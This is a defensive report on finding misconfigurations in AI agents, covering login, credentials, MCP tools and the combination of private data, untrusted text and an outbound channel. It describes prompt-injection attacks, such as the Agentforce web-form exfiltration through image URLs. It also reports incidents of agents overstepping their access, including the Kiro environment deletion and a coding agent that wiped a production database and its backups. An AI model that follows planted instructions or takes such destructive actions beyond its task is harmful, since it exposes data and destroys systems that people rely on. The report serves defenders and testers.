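# Evaluating AI agents for misconfiguration before deployment

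## The parts of an AI system and what counts as a misconfiguration

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. A chatbot on a shop's website can only produce text, while an agent there can also look up an order, change a delivery address or pay out a refund. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text, so it can't do these things alone. A person or team, called the builder, has to give it instructions, connect it to the order database and the payment service, and supply the access keys for both. The model together with all of this is the assembled system. Some builders are programmers, and others are office staff who use a low-code product such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where they build an agent largely by filling in forms and choosing options. The product or framework in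 which the builder works is the platform.

A misconfiguration is a setting or combination of settings that gives an AI system, or the people who can reach it, more access than the system needs for its purpose. Many begin as conveniences. For example, a builder turns off the login to test faster and forgets to turn it back on. Evaluating an agent before deployment means searching for these errors while only the builder and testers can reach it.

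### The parts and their settings

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by the cyber security agencies of five countries, lists the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an AI system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds prompts, safety policies, monitoring and the human operators. The longer list is better for finding misconfigurations because the builder makes choices about nearly everything on it. For example, a mail-order shop building an agent to tell customers where their parcels are and issue small refunds would have to choose the agent's prompts, safety policies and monitoring as well as its model and tools.

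The builder first chooses the model and its version, how random its answers are, and the maximum number of steps it may take. These choices alone rarely expand what the agent can access, because the model has no direct access to anything. To use a tool, the model produces a short piece of text with the tool's name and the values to fill in, such as an order number. The host software, the ordinary program that runs around the model, reads that text, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

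Many settings belong to the host software, including who must log in, who may open the agent, which files and network addresses the program can reach, and what it records. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has safe defaults, requiring a login for each new agent and sharing it with no one. A builder who selects "No authentication" gets a warning, and anyone with the link can then open the agent.

The system prompt is the standing text that the model receives before every conversation. In it, the builder states the agent's purpose, what it should refuse and when it should pass a customer on to a person. Builders sometimes rely on it for limits it can't guarantee. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "Never refund more than £50", but a £50 ceiling in the payment service holds whatever the model produces. Passwords are not safe in the prompt either, because users can sometimes get the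 model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise builders to treat prompts as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage".

Tools are the functions that the model can call. The builder chooses which tools to attach, whether each can only read or can also change things, which values the model can fill in, and which calls need a person's approval. An email tool that writes only to the customer's registered address is fairly low-risk. If the model can fill in any recipient, the same tool becomes an outbound channel that can send data to any outside address.

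Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a single connection can bring in many, including some the agent doesn't need. The builder chooses the servers, which of their tools to switch on, and the credentials they run with. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists ten common misconfigurations, with one entry devoted to MCP tools that builders copy from one agent to another or leave active after they are no longer needed.

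A permission is a right to do a particular thing, such as reading the orders table or paying money out. A credential, such as a password, key or token, proves to a service that the caller holds such rights. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person authorize one program to act for them in another service, within stated limits, without handing over a password. The builder decides whether the agent acts with the rights of the customer using it, of an account made for the agent, or of the builder. With maker credentials, the agent has its builder's rights no matter who is using it, so even when a customer asks about a parcel, the agent has an employee's access. The builder also decides whether to store the keys in a protected store or paste them into the agent's definition, where anyone who can open the definition can read them.

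Memory is what the agent keeps from one conversation to the next. The builder sets how long it lasts and whether each customer has a separate store. If all customers share one store, one customer's address can appear in another's chat. Retrieved data is text that the host software finds and adds to the model's input, such as the shop's returns policy or customer files. The builder chooses which folders the software searches and whether it returns only text that the person asking is allowed to see. Filters check text entering or leaving the model, for instance to block card numbers. The builder turns them on or off, sets how strict they are and decides which text passes through them; a filter applied only to the chat window doesn't check text in retrieved documents.

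### Least privilege and prompt injection

The standard for most of these settings is least privilege. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as the principle that a system should restrict users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of breaches: a calendar bot that can access everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

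The rule is decades older than agents, and it is harder to apply to them than to ordinary programs. A programmer can tell from an invoice printer's code which files it opens. An agent's steps depend on what people ask it to do, and a builder who cannot foresee the requests has a motive to grant every permission that might be useful. The rule also requires a stated purpose that sets limits. A reviewer can check each limit in "reports delivery status and refunds up to £50 on the customer's own orders", but "helps customers" sets none.

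Excess access is more harmful because an agent may follow instructions from people other than its builder. The system prompt, the customer's message and retrieved documents all reach the model as text, and it can mistake any of them for an instruction. Prompt injection is text from a user or an outside source that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call it indirect when the text is in external content, such as a web page, an email or a tool's result, and the application adds it to the model's input. For example, someone could use an order's delivery notes to request refunds on the last twenty orders, then wait for the shop's agent to look up that order. The attacker needs no password for the payment service because the agent already has access to it, and could try to use any of the agent's other permissions in the same way.

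Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. An attacker may use prompt injection for that purpose, but may also use it to steal data or misuse a tool, and these attacks can succeed without the model writing anything that looks offensive or dangerous.

### Misconfigurations, bugs, bad behaviour and incidents

NIST's glossary defines a *misconfiguration* essentially as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or someone can trigger by accident. NIST generally counts misconfigurations as vulnerabilities themselves, but its programme for validating security products uses "vulnerability" only for software flaws, so one count of vulnerabilities may include misconfigurations while another excludes them.

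Suppose the shop's builder switched off the login for testing and published the agent without switching it back on. This is a misconfiguration because the software works as its makers intended and changing one setting fixes the problem.

Suppose instead that the refund tool pays twice because its code never checks whether an order has already been refunded. This is a coding bug, and somebody has to rewrite the code to fix it. *The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010) calls this a software flaw, an unintended error in the design or coding of software.

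The model may behave badly even when the login and the code are both in order. For example, it may refund undamaged goods because it was instructed to satisfy customers and refunds satisfy them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots.

An incident is an event in which data, systems or people are actually harmed or exposed, such as a stranger opening the unprotected agent and copying customers' addresses. A misconfiguration can exist for years without causing an incident. NIST defines "incident" more broadly, to include imminent jeopardy to a system and violations of security policy, so the missing login might count as an incident from the day the agent is published if company policy requires a login. The narrower definition is better for weighing evidence, because under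 the broader one a count of bad settings can be mistaken for a count of damage.

All of these problems can contribute to a single loss. For example, a stranger gets in because there is no login, the model follows the stranger's instruction, and the faulty tool makes the payment twice.

"Misconfiguration" needs a more careful definition for agents than for older software. Scarfone and Mell distinguish a security configuration issue from the misuse of a feature by asking what the setting changes. A switch for an email program's anti-phishing check affects only security, so a bad choice there is a configuration issue. A switch that turns off all formatted email changes what the program can do, so they class a weakness connected with it as feature misuse. By that test, attaching a payment tool to an agent would never be a configuration issue, because the tool adds a function. But attaching a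 tool also grants access in the same step. Comparing an agent's access with its purpose avoids this problem. A payment tool belongs on the refund agent, but it is a misconfiguration on an agent that only gives out opening hours.

Vague or missing instructions are a borderline case of misconfiguration. Microsoft calls them a significant configuration gap because instructions are the main way to hold a model to its purpose, and an agent without them is easier to steer with hostile prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate lists ambiguous tasks under behaviour, as a cause of agents misreading what people want. Both classifications are defensible. An empty system prompt grants no permissions, so an agent that can read only public opening hours may be less useful with one but is no more dangerous. If the agent also has a payment tool, the model has no instructions on when a refund is due, and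 the empty prompt and the tool together allow more than the agent's purpose requires. Better instructions would help, but a limit in the payment tool would be more reliable.

According to Microsoft, an autonomous system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would probably not approve, because its boundaries were unclear or its permissions too broad.

### Why a test of the model does not settle the matter

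A developer can test a model on its own by sending it thousands of prompts and recording how often it gives a harmful answer or follows a planted instruction. This measures the text that the model produces, but the effects of that text depend on the host software and the tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot, which is cut off from other systems, but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

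The same model, with the same test result, can do different amounts of harm depending on the agent's tools and their limits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model follows a planted instruction once in a thousand attempts in tests, and that the shop's agent meets ten thousand such attempts in a year. About ten will succeed. If the agent can only read the delivery status of the customer's own order, the result is about ten strange replies. If it has a payment tool with a ceiling of £50 per conversation, the shop could lose about £500. Without a ceiling, the shop could lose the entire balance of the account.

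Read-only access doesn't guarantee safety either, because a tool that can read every customer's file can also disclose those files. Retrieved data can leak even when the model makes no mistake. For example, an employee asks an office agent about pay, the search returns a salary list that the employee has no right to open, and the model summarises it accurately. For this reason, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want privacy evaluated across the whole application. Training a model not to repeat its training data doesn't fix a search with too much access, and access rules on the search don't protect a password in the system prompt.

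Model tests are still useful. If a model follows planted instructions a tenth as often and attackers do not adapt, the expected number of successful attacks also falls to a tenth, which for the shop means from about ten a year to about one. But the tests cannot measure how much damage each successful attack will do.

### Misconfiguration in ordinary software

Developers were misconfiguring web applications long before AI agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community under a nonprofit foundation, publishes free security guidance. Its *A05:2021* (2021) gives examples such as a server that lists its directories, which lets an attacker download the application's compiled code and study it for flaws, and cloud storage whose default sharing permissions give the provider's other customers access.

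Scarfone and Mell thought such problems unavoidable, for reasons that also apply to agents. Many settings increase security by reducing function, and the most secure choice can leave the software useless. Other settings help security in one way and hurt it in another. Locking an account after one wrong password is the best defence against guessing, but it locks out everyone who mistypes and lets an attacker lock out any user with one false attempt. A reviewer therefore cannot just set everything to its strictest value, and has to consider what the system is for.

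The OWASP Top 10 is the best-known ranking of such risks. Its latest edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), ranks security misconfiguration second, behind broken access control and up from fifth in 2021. Security companies and other contributors, some of them anonymous, donated data on more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of weakness, they reported the number of applications affected, regardless of how many instances each had. By this measure, 3.00 percent of the applications tested had one or more of the 16 weakness types in the misconfiguration category. That figure comes from OWASP's own introduction, but an unofficial copy of the category's text, myctrl.tools' *Security Misconfiguration*, reports some form of misconfiguration in 100 percent of applications, so the two figures cannot both measure the same thing.

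The rank reflects more than frequency. Cryptographic failures appeared in a larger share of applications, 3.80 percent, but rank fourth because OWASP also uses scores for how easily attackers can exploit a weakness and how much damage it does. OWASP acknowledges that the data mostly cover what automated tests can find and lag behind new kinds of attack. It takes eight of the ten categories from the data and the other two from a survey of practitioners. The applications in the donated data are also not a random sample of the world's software.

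OWASP finds the rise of misconfiguration unsurprising, since software engineers keep moving more of an application's behaviour into configuration. Agents have even more of their behaviour set this way. The shop's agent has all the settings of an ordinary web application, plus a prompt, a set of tools, a memory and a choice of whose credentials to use. The 3 percent figure describes web applications, however, so it is weak evidence of how many agents are misconfigured.

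## How a small configuration choice becomes a security incident

### A help-desk agent without a login

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a hypothetical help-desk agent of a kind they said is more common in real companies than readers might expect. In the example, a member of a company's support team builds the agent in Copilot Studio, gives it simple instructions, and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customer information. The builder then decides that the agent needs no login, because only colleagues will use it. Nobody reviews the agent before it goes live, and the security team gets no alert.

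Giving a link only to colleagues doesn't keep other people out. An employee might paste it into an email to a customer or keep it after leaving the company.

A stranger who opens the agent can ask for one customer's details, then for the next customer's. This takes no prompt injection, since the agent is meant to look up customers. A filter for hostile text would probably let the questions through, because they look like the ones support staff routinely ask. The database accepts the requests because they arrive over the connection the builder set up.

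How much the stranger can read depends on the credentials behind that connection. Someone who hasn't logged in has no permissions for the tool to use, so the tool has to run under either an account made for the agent or the builder's own account. If it uses the builder's account, known as maker credentials, the stranger can read everything in the database that the builder can.

Before publishing an agent, someone can check whether it requires a login by opening its link in a browser where no one is signed in. If a chat window appears instead of a login page, the agent is open to the public. Microsoft also gives administrators a ready-made search for agents that don't require a login, and they can block such agents in one environment or across the company.

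Microsoft uses the example to introduce ten misconfigurations that its researchers have seen in practice:

| Misconfiguration | How it often starts | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing with the whole organisation or large groups | Sharing with everyone is quicker than choosing people | Any employee, or an intruder with one employee's account, can set off the agent's actions |
| No login | The builder turns it off for testing or thinks it is optional | Anyone with the link can use the agent's tools and data |
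| Risky direct web requests | The builder copies a sample request or tries out an internal address | The agent sends unencrypted data or bypasses the checks in the platform's own connectors |
| Email to outside addresses, or to any address the model fills in | The builder adds email for tests or notifications and doesn't restrict the recipient | A planted instruction can send internal data out |
| Dormant agents, connections and actions | The team moves on to newer agents | A forgotten agent still answers, sometimes with its builder's rights |
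| Maker credentials | They are convenient during development, and some tools use them by default | Every user gets the builder's access |
| Passwords or keys in the agent's definition | The builder pastes one in while debugging | Anyone who can read the definition can use the key |
| MCP tools that nobody reviews | They are on by default, come with a copied agent or outlast their purpose | The agent can reach systems it doesn't need |
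| No instructions for the model | The builder leaves them blank or unfinished | Users and hostile prompts can steer the agent more easily |
| No active owner | The owner leaves or loses their account | Outdated logic and access stay in place |

Microsoft says the help-desk agent has more than half of these misconfigurations but doesn't list them. Its description includes the missing login and an MCP tool that nobody reviewed. The agent probably also had wide sharing, thin instructions and maker credentials, which makes five. A sixth, such as a key pasted into a tool, would depend on details that the description leaves out. The builder made only two significant decisions, connecting the database and dropping the login, and they account for most of the problems.

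A review before release can't find every problem in the table. An agent can lose its owner or fall out of use months after publication, so someone has to check for those problems later. Microsoft based the list on its own product and gives no counts, so the list helps a reviewer decide where to look but doesn't show which errors are most common.

### Test settings that survive publication

Microsoft traces half of its list to development and testing: the missing login, direct web requests, unrestricted email, maker credentials and pasted keys. Builders overlook these settings partly because the settings make no difference to them. For example, while the builder is the only user, an agent acting with the builder's rights gives the same answers as one acting with the user's rights.

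Suppose the manager of the mail-order shop builds an agent to answer staff questions about holidays and shifts. The manager connects it to the shop's document store with maker credentials and tests it with fifty questions, all of which it answers well. After publication, a warehouse worker asks how much holiday pay to expect, and the agent quotes a colleague's payslip, which the manager is allowed to open but the worker is not. The only change since the tests is that someone other than the manager is using the agent. Its settings are the same, and no one has attacked it.

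To find this problem, a tester has to sign in as someone with fewer rights than the manager, ask the agent for a document that this person cannot open, and confirm that the agent cannot fetch it either. More questions from the manager would not have revealed the problem.

Copilot Studio shows a warning when a builder switches a tool to maker credentials. The warning should prevent some accidents, but it does less for a builder who makes the change on purpose, intends to reverse it and forgets. Microsoft therefore suggests that administrators set different rules for the environments where people develop agents and where they publish them. Administrators can, for instance, allow direct web requests during development and block them in published agents. An agent that still depends on such a request should then fail when it is published, and a builder is much more likely to notice a broken agent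 than one with too much access.

### The confused deputy

The shop's payslip problem is an example of a confused deputy. The deputy is a program that acts for other people but has rights of its own. It is "confused" when it uses those rights for someone who doesn't have them. The service behind the deputy allows this because it checks only the deputy's identity.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a company's agent installs security patches and can write to any part of the file system on company devices. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". Firewall logs record network traffic and can reveal an attack. The agent does both because its permissions cover both, although the employee has no right to delete the logs.

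The other example is a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviewed those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker takes over one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the activity looks like a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the company takes longer to notice the attack.

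Builders can prevent this in two main ways. The agent can pass on the identity of the person asking and let the service decide what that person may do. This works well for documents, where each employee already has access rights. It works less well when the users are members of the public with no accounts in the company's systems, or when the agent runs overnight and nobody is asking. In those cases the builder has to reduce the agent's own rights until it would be acceptable for any user to exercise all of them. If the patch agent could write only to the folders where software is installed, it could not delete the logs, no matter who asked.

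A reviewer can check for a confused deputy by identifying actions that the agent can take but its least trusted user cannot take directly. A tester then signs in as such a user and asks the agent to do each one.

### Access wider than the task

An AI agent with too much access can do damage without any attacker. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers were using. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption.

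Amazon replied publicly the next day that the interruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions. The service, Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and denied that AI was the cause, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The company had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

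Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such changes, but the engineers involved did not need that approval.

The two sides also disagree about a second, earlier outage, which the Financial Times reported involved another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but did not deny that the event happened. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place elsewhere in Amazon, and the company had earlier described both events to the Financial Times as user error.

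In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far.

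In both accounts of the December outage, the engineer's role included more rights than anyone intended, and Kiro could use them. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. But an engineer who knows that customers depend on a system will rarely repair it by deleting it, while an agent may treat deletion as an ordinary way to fix a fault. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, though it gave no figures. Neither account makes clear whether a person approved the deletion itself.

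Comparing the role's permissions with the task would have caught the error. The engineer or a reviewer could have listed what the role allowed, noticed that it included deleting a live environment, and removed that permission before starting Kiro. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This is a useful second barrier, but it depends on the reviewer understanding what the agent might do with that access.

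*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company founder lifeof_jer, describes a more serious loss. The coding product Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted them. When the founder asked why, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken.

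That list is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. The account also comes only from the founder, who blames failures at two suppliers as well. Still, if it is accurate, a single request destroyed both the data and its backups. Text rules did not prevent this, but a credential that could not delete backups would have. A reviewer can look for the same weakness by checking what each of the agent's credentials can delete and whether there is a backup that none of them can reach.

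### Secrets and databases left readable

Sometimes the data or passwords behind an agent are stored where anyone can read them, so a stranger can get them without using the agent. This happened at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which went viral in January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of the code from his design.

Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. A site that uses Supabase normally includes a key in the code it sends to each visitor's browser. Anyone can find this key, which is safe as long as the database has rules, called Row Level Security, that limit which rows each visitor can read or change. Moltbook's database did not have these rules, so anyone with the key had full access to the database.

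Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and found its database key within minutes. They used the key to request the names and secret tokens of three agents. A properly configured database would have returned an empty list or an error, but this one returned the tokens. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent.

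About 4.75 million records were open to anyone, including tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, which users had allowed their agents to exchange because they believed the messages were private. One missing setting at Moltbook had therefore also exposed accounts at OpenAI, an unrelated company.

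Visitors could also change the data. Wiz's researchers edited a live post to prove it, and pointed out that an attacker could have planted prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook protected the first tables at 23:29. An hour later the researchers found that they could still edit posts. Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found three more open tables, and Moltbook made the last repair at 01:00. Someone who tested only whether the private tables were still readable would have concluded too early that the problem was solved.

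Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in publicising such findings, but its account has independent support. 404 Media reported that another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had separately found the same open database. Private data was exposed, so this was an incident and not just a weakness, although Wiz does not report that criminals copied anything.

The request for three agents' tokens would also have worked as a test before launch. A tester would send it without logging in, repeat it for every table, and then try to change a row.

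A convenience feature can also make passwords public. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) describes a case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks the developer for approval before it runs a command on their computer. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project's folder. When the developer uploads the project to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, the password may go with it.

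The security firm Apiiro searched public projects for such files and found 1,122 secrets in them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). It found another 1,160 in older versions of projects, in a settings file that teams share, and in saved conversations with agents. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of public copies of the file, so the outlets disagree about what the figure counts. Neither outlet gives the total number of projects, which is needed to work out how often the feature leaks a password.

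Developers can search a project for passwords before uploading it, and many programs do this automatically. The search has to cover earlier versions, because GitHub keeps them even after a developer deletes the file containing the password from the current version. Once a password has been public, the only safe course is to replace it.

### Trust that has gone stale

Access that is appropriate when granted can become dangerous later, even if no setting changes. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with another hypothetical case, in which a company uses an agent to sort customers' support tickets and look up their accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its permissions. At start-up, the company gives the component broad access, and the system determines what it may do and stores that decision.

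An attacker later takes over the scheduling component. The agent still relies on the stored decision, so the attacker can use account-management functions that should require a new check for each request. This agent is not isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those, reads customers' data and manipulates payments.

A tester can look for stored decisions by withdrawing a permission the agent has just used, while the agent is still running, and then requesting the same action again. If the action succeeds, the agent is relying on an old decision. More frequent checks are only part of the solution, because the company gave the scheduling component broad access, and a new check against the same broad rule would give the same answer. The check has to use information specific to the request, such as whether this customer has an open ticket, or new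 information, such as a report that an attacker controls the component.

Businesses use Salesforce software to store records of customers and of "leads", people who might become customers. Employees can have agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce product search those records. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found a way for a stranger to make such an agent send lead records out of the company.

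*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes an attack that began with an ordinary web form where visitors leave their contact details. Salesforce adds each entry to the business's records as a new lead. The researchers typed instructions for the agent into the form's description field, which accepts long text. These had no effect until an employee asked the agent a routine question about the new lead. The agent then read the description and followed the instructions in it as well as the employee's.

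Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces the planted text, which contained instructions for the agent to provide the leads' email addresses and end its answer with an image whose web address contained them. A browser displays an image by sending a request to the server at that address, so the request would carry the email addresses to the attacker, and the employee would notice at most a missing picture.

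Salesforce defended against this by allowing the browser to load images only from a list of approved domains. But the company had let its registration of one of those domains expire. The researchers registered the domain, and the browser then sent the data to their server.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce took the domain back. On 8 September, Salesforce began blocking agents from sending output to addresses that a business had not marked as trusted. In its public statement, Salesforce confirmed the vulnerability and this fix but did not mention the expired domain, so that detail comes from Noma. Martin reports no criminal use of the flaw, so under the narrow definition it was a serious weakness and not an incident.

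An ordinary security test might well have missed this. A tester who planted similar instructions and tried to send the data to an unlisted server would have seen the browser block the request and concluded that the defence worked. The reliable check is to look up who owns each domain on the list and when its registration expires.

The repair also relies on a list. According to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a newer product hides web addresses in its answers by default, and administrators add the outside sources they want to connect, such as Google Drive. This default is safer, but someone still has to remove an entry when the business stops using the source or the domain changes hands.

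### Safe parts in an unsafe combination

Besides the expired domain, the Agentforce attack needed an agent that could read private records and a stranger's text that reached it. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the flaw a "classic lethal trifecta" case. "Lethal trifecta" is his 2025 term for the combination of private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel in one agent.

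The untrusted text can carry a prompt injection, the private data is what the attacker can steal, and the outbound channel is how the data reaches the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing. Without private data, for example, the Agentforce agent could have sent the attacker only what the attacker had typed.

In Agentforce, every feature had a legitimate purpose. A sales agent has to read sales records, a contact form has to accept text from strangers, and pictures make answers easier to read. A reviewer who checked each feature separately could reasonably have approved them all.

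The reviewer only has to mark each tool and data source with whichever of the three properties it has. Some have more than one, and an email tool that can read the inbox and send messages has all three. If each property appears at least once anywhere in the agent, the combination is present. The reviewer doesn't have to examine every group of three tools, such as the 120 in an agent with 10 tools. One new tool can complete the combination, so the reviewer has to mark the whole agent again whenever the builder adds something.

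Several agents can also have all three properties between them. Suppose the shop has one agent that reads customers' emails and writes summaries, and another that reads those summaries, looks up orders and contacts couriers. The first agent can copy an instruction planted in an email into its summary, so the reviewer has to treat the summaries as untrusted. If the reviewer counts them as trusted text, neither agent will appear to have all three properties.

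A builder who finds this combination must decide which part to remove. Removing the private data usually defeats the purpose of the agent. Filtering untrusted text helps, but an attacker who keeps trying may get past even a filter that misses only one attack in a hundred. The outbound channel is often the easiest to restrict, because ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted addresses regardless of what the model writes. Salesforce chose this option. Its patches are meant to stop stolen data from getting out, though its agents may still follow planted instructions. Microsoft similarly advises builders to fix the recipient of an agent's emails or limit it to approved domains, and not to let the model choose.

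The three-part test covers only data theft, so an agent can pass it and still do great damage. As far as the published accounts show, neither the outage at Amazon nor the deleted database involved a stranger's text or an outbound channel. A planted instruction can also make an agent cancel an order or reset a password without sending anything out. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* deal with this danger separately. In August 2025 the company changed a series of standard Agentforce actions, including those two, so that the agent asks a person to confirm before it carries them out.

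The test also gives the wrong answer for the help-desk agent if the reviewer applies it mechanically. The agent doesn't require a login, so the user may be a stranger. In that case, the user's questions are untrusted text and the agent's replies are an outbound channel. A reviewer who checks only for an email tool and outside documents would find neither, and could conclude that the agent has only private data.

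### How quickly attackers find mistakes

Builders sometimes accept a risky setting because it will be in place only briefly. They might turn off the login for an afternoon so that a colleague can try the agent. The risk depends on how often attackers check for open agents. As an illustration, suppose an attacker checks each public address once every thirty days, at a random time. If the agent is open for eight hours, the attacker has about a one in ninety chance of finding it open. A program that checks every address once an hour will find it within an hour.

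People can already find such errors quickly by hand, as Wiz did at Moltbook, but a person has to choose a target and spend time on it. AI agents can now do much of this work. Salesforce describes a 2026 ransomware attack, in which criminals make data unusable and demand money to restore it. The security firm Sysdig reported the case and named the attacker JadePuffer. A person started the operation, and an AI agent then carried out the whole technical intrusion by itself, beginning with the search for weaknesses. One attack is little evidence of how common this has become, but it shows that the slow part of an intrusion no longer needs a skilled person's time.

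Repairing a flaw can take much longer than finding it. Moltbook closed its database about three hours after Wiz's report, with the researchers' help. Salesforce took six weeks to restrict untrusted addresses. In both cases, the people who found the problem reported it and waited, which an automated attacker would not do. A builder who wants a colleague to try an agent without a login should first put it on a private network, where outside programs cannot reach it.

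## How common misconfigurations are and whether they predict incidents

The public knows about the errors at Moltbook and Amazon because someone noticed and disclosed them. Such cases can't show how many other agents have the same errors without an incident so far. To find out, researchers have to check large numbers of systems, including those where nothing has gone wrong.

Most of these counts measure exposure, meaning how many systems an outsider could misuse. They rarely measure exploitation, because victims often don't notice it and attackers have no reason to report it.

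### MCP servers without a login

MCP servers are fairly easy to count because many are on the public internet and reply to a standard opening message. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Shodan and FOFA, which catalogue machines connected to the internet, for traces typical of MCP. They found 28,715 addresses. A script sent each one the opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

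Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) offered their tools without requiring a credential. Another 2,312 (29.00 percent) used a static key, a fixed string that works for whoever holds it until someone replaces it. The remaining 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a figure that sounds far worse, with authentication deficiencies on 380 of the 414 servers tested (91.8 percent). Those 414 were among 640 servers that Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed in four scans in July 2026. The scans used eleven sources, including Shodan, FOFA, code-sharing sites and directories of MCP servers.

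Much of the difference comes from how deficient servers are defined. The 380 servers are those without OAuth, including any with a strong static key. By that standard, the rate in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.55 percent. In one scan, Padilla also counted the servers where a stranger could run a tool without a credential, and that rate was lower than Zhou and colleagues' rate.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
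|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

Padilla's discussion describes the 91.8 percent as "unauthenticated", which is wrong for any server with a working static key. However, Padilla adds that many of the static keys in the reported cases were predictable or empty, and such keys provide no protection.

The samples also differ. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange, and did not test servers that returned an authentication error. Well-protected servers often reject unauthenticated clients at that point, so Padilla's 414 servers probably include too few of them, which would raise the share without OAuth. The gap in the bottom row may come from how far each test went. Zhou and colleagues used a script that classified servers by the opening exchange, while Padilla checked whether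 a server would run a tool. A server that lists its tools for everyone but requires a key to run one could count as open in Zhou and colleagues' study and closed in Padilla's.

Neither sample represents all MCP servers, since both leave out those on a developer's own computer or inside a company's network. One operator can also appear many times. When Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at 1,118 of their OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as duplicates. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later, including only 9 of the 41 that Padilla rated most dangerous. A server that disappears may come back at another address with the same fault.

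An open server is not always misconfigured. One that offers public bus times needs no login, and neither study compared each server's access with its purpose. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one held a company's customer records. The company had meant it for internal use and left off the login by mistake, so anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. This is a real case of the error in Microsoft's help-desk example. Zhou and colleagues report no criminal use of this server. They don't give the size of their selection, so this case can't be used to estimate how many of the other 3,232 servers have the same problem.

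In the newest count, 53 percent of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication (Aleinikov, 2026, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*). This count deserves less weight because it comes from a personal blog and uses data from a service called AllMCPs. Together, the three counts suggest that somewhere between a fifth and a half of MCP servers on the public internet require no authentication.

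Counts of "risky" servers are much less informative. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of servers as risky. The study concluded that those warnings were unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63 percent of servers in its lowest risk band.

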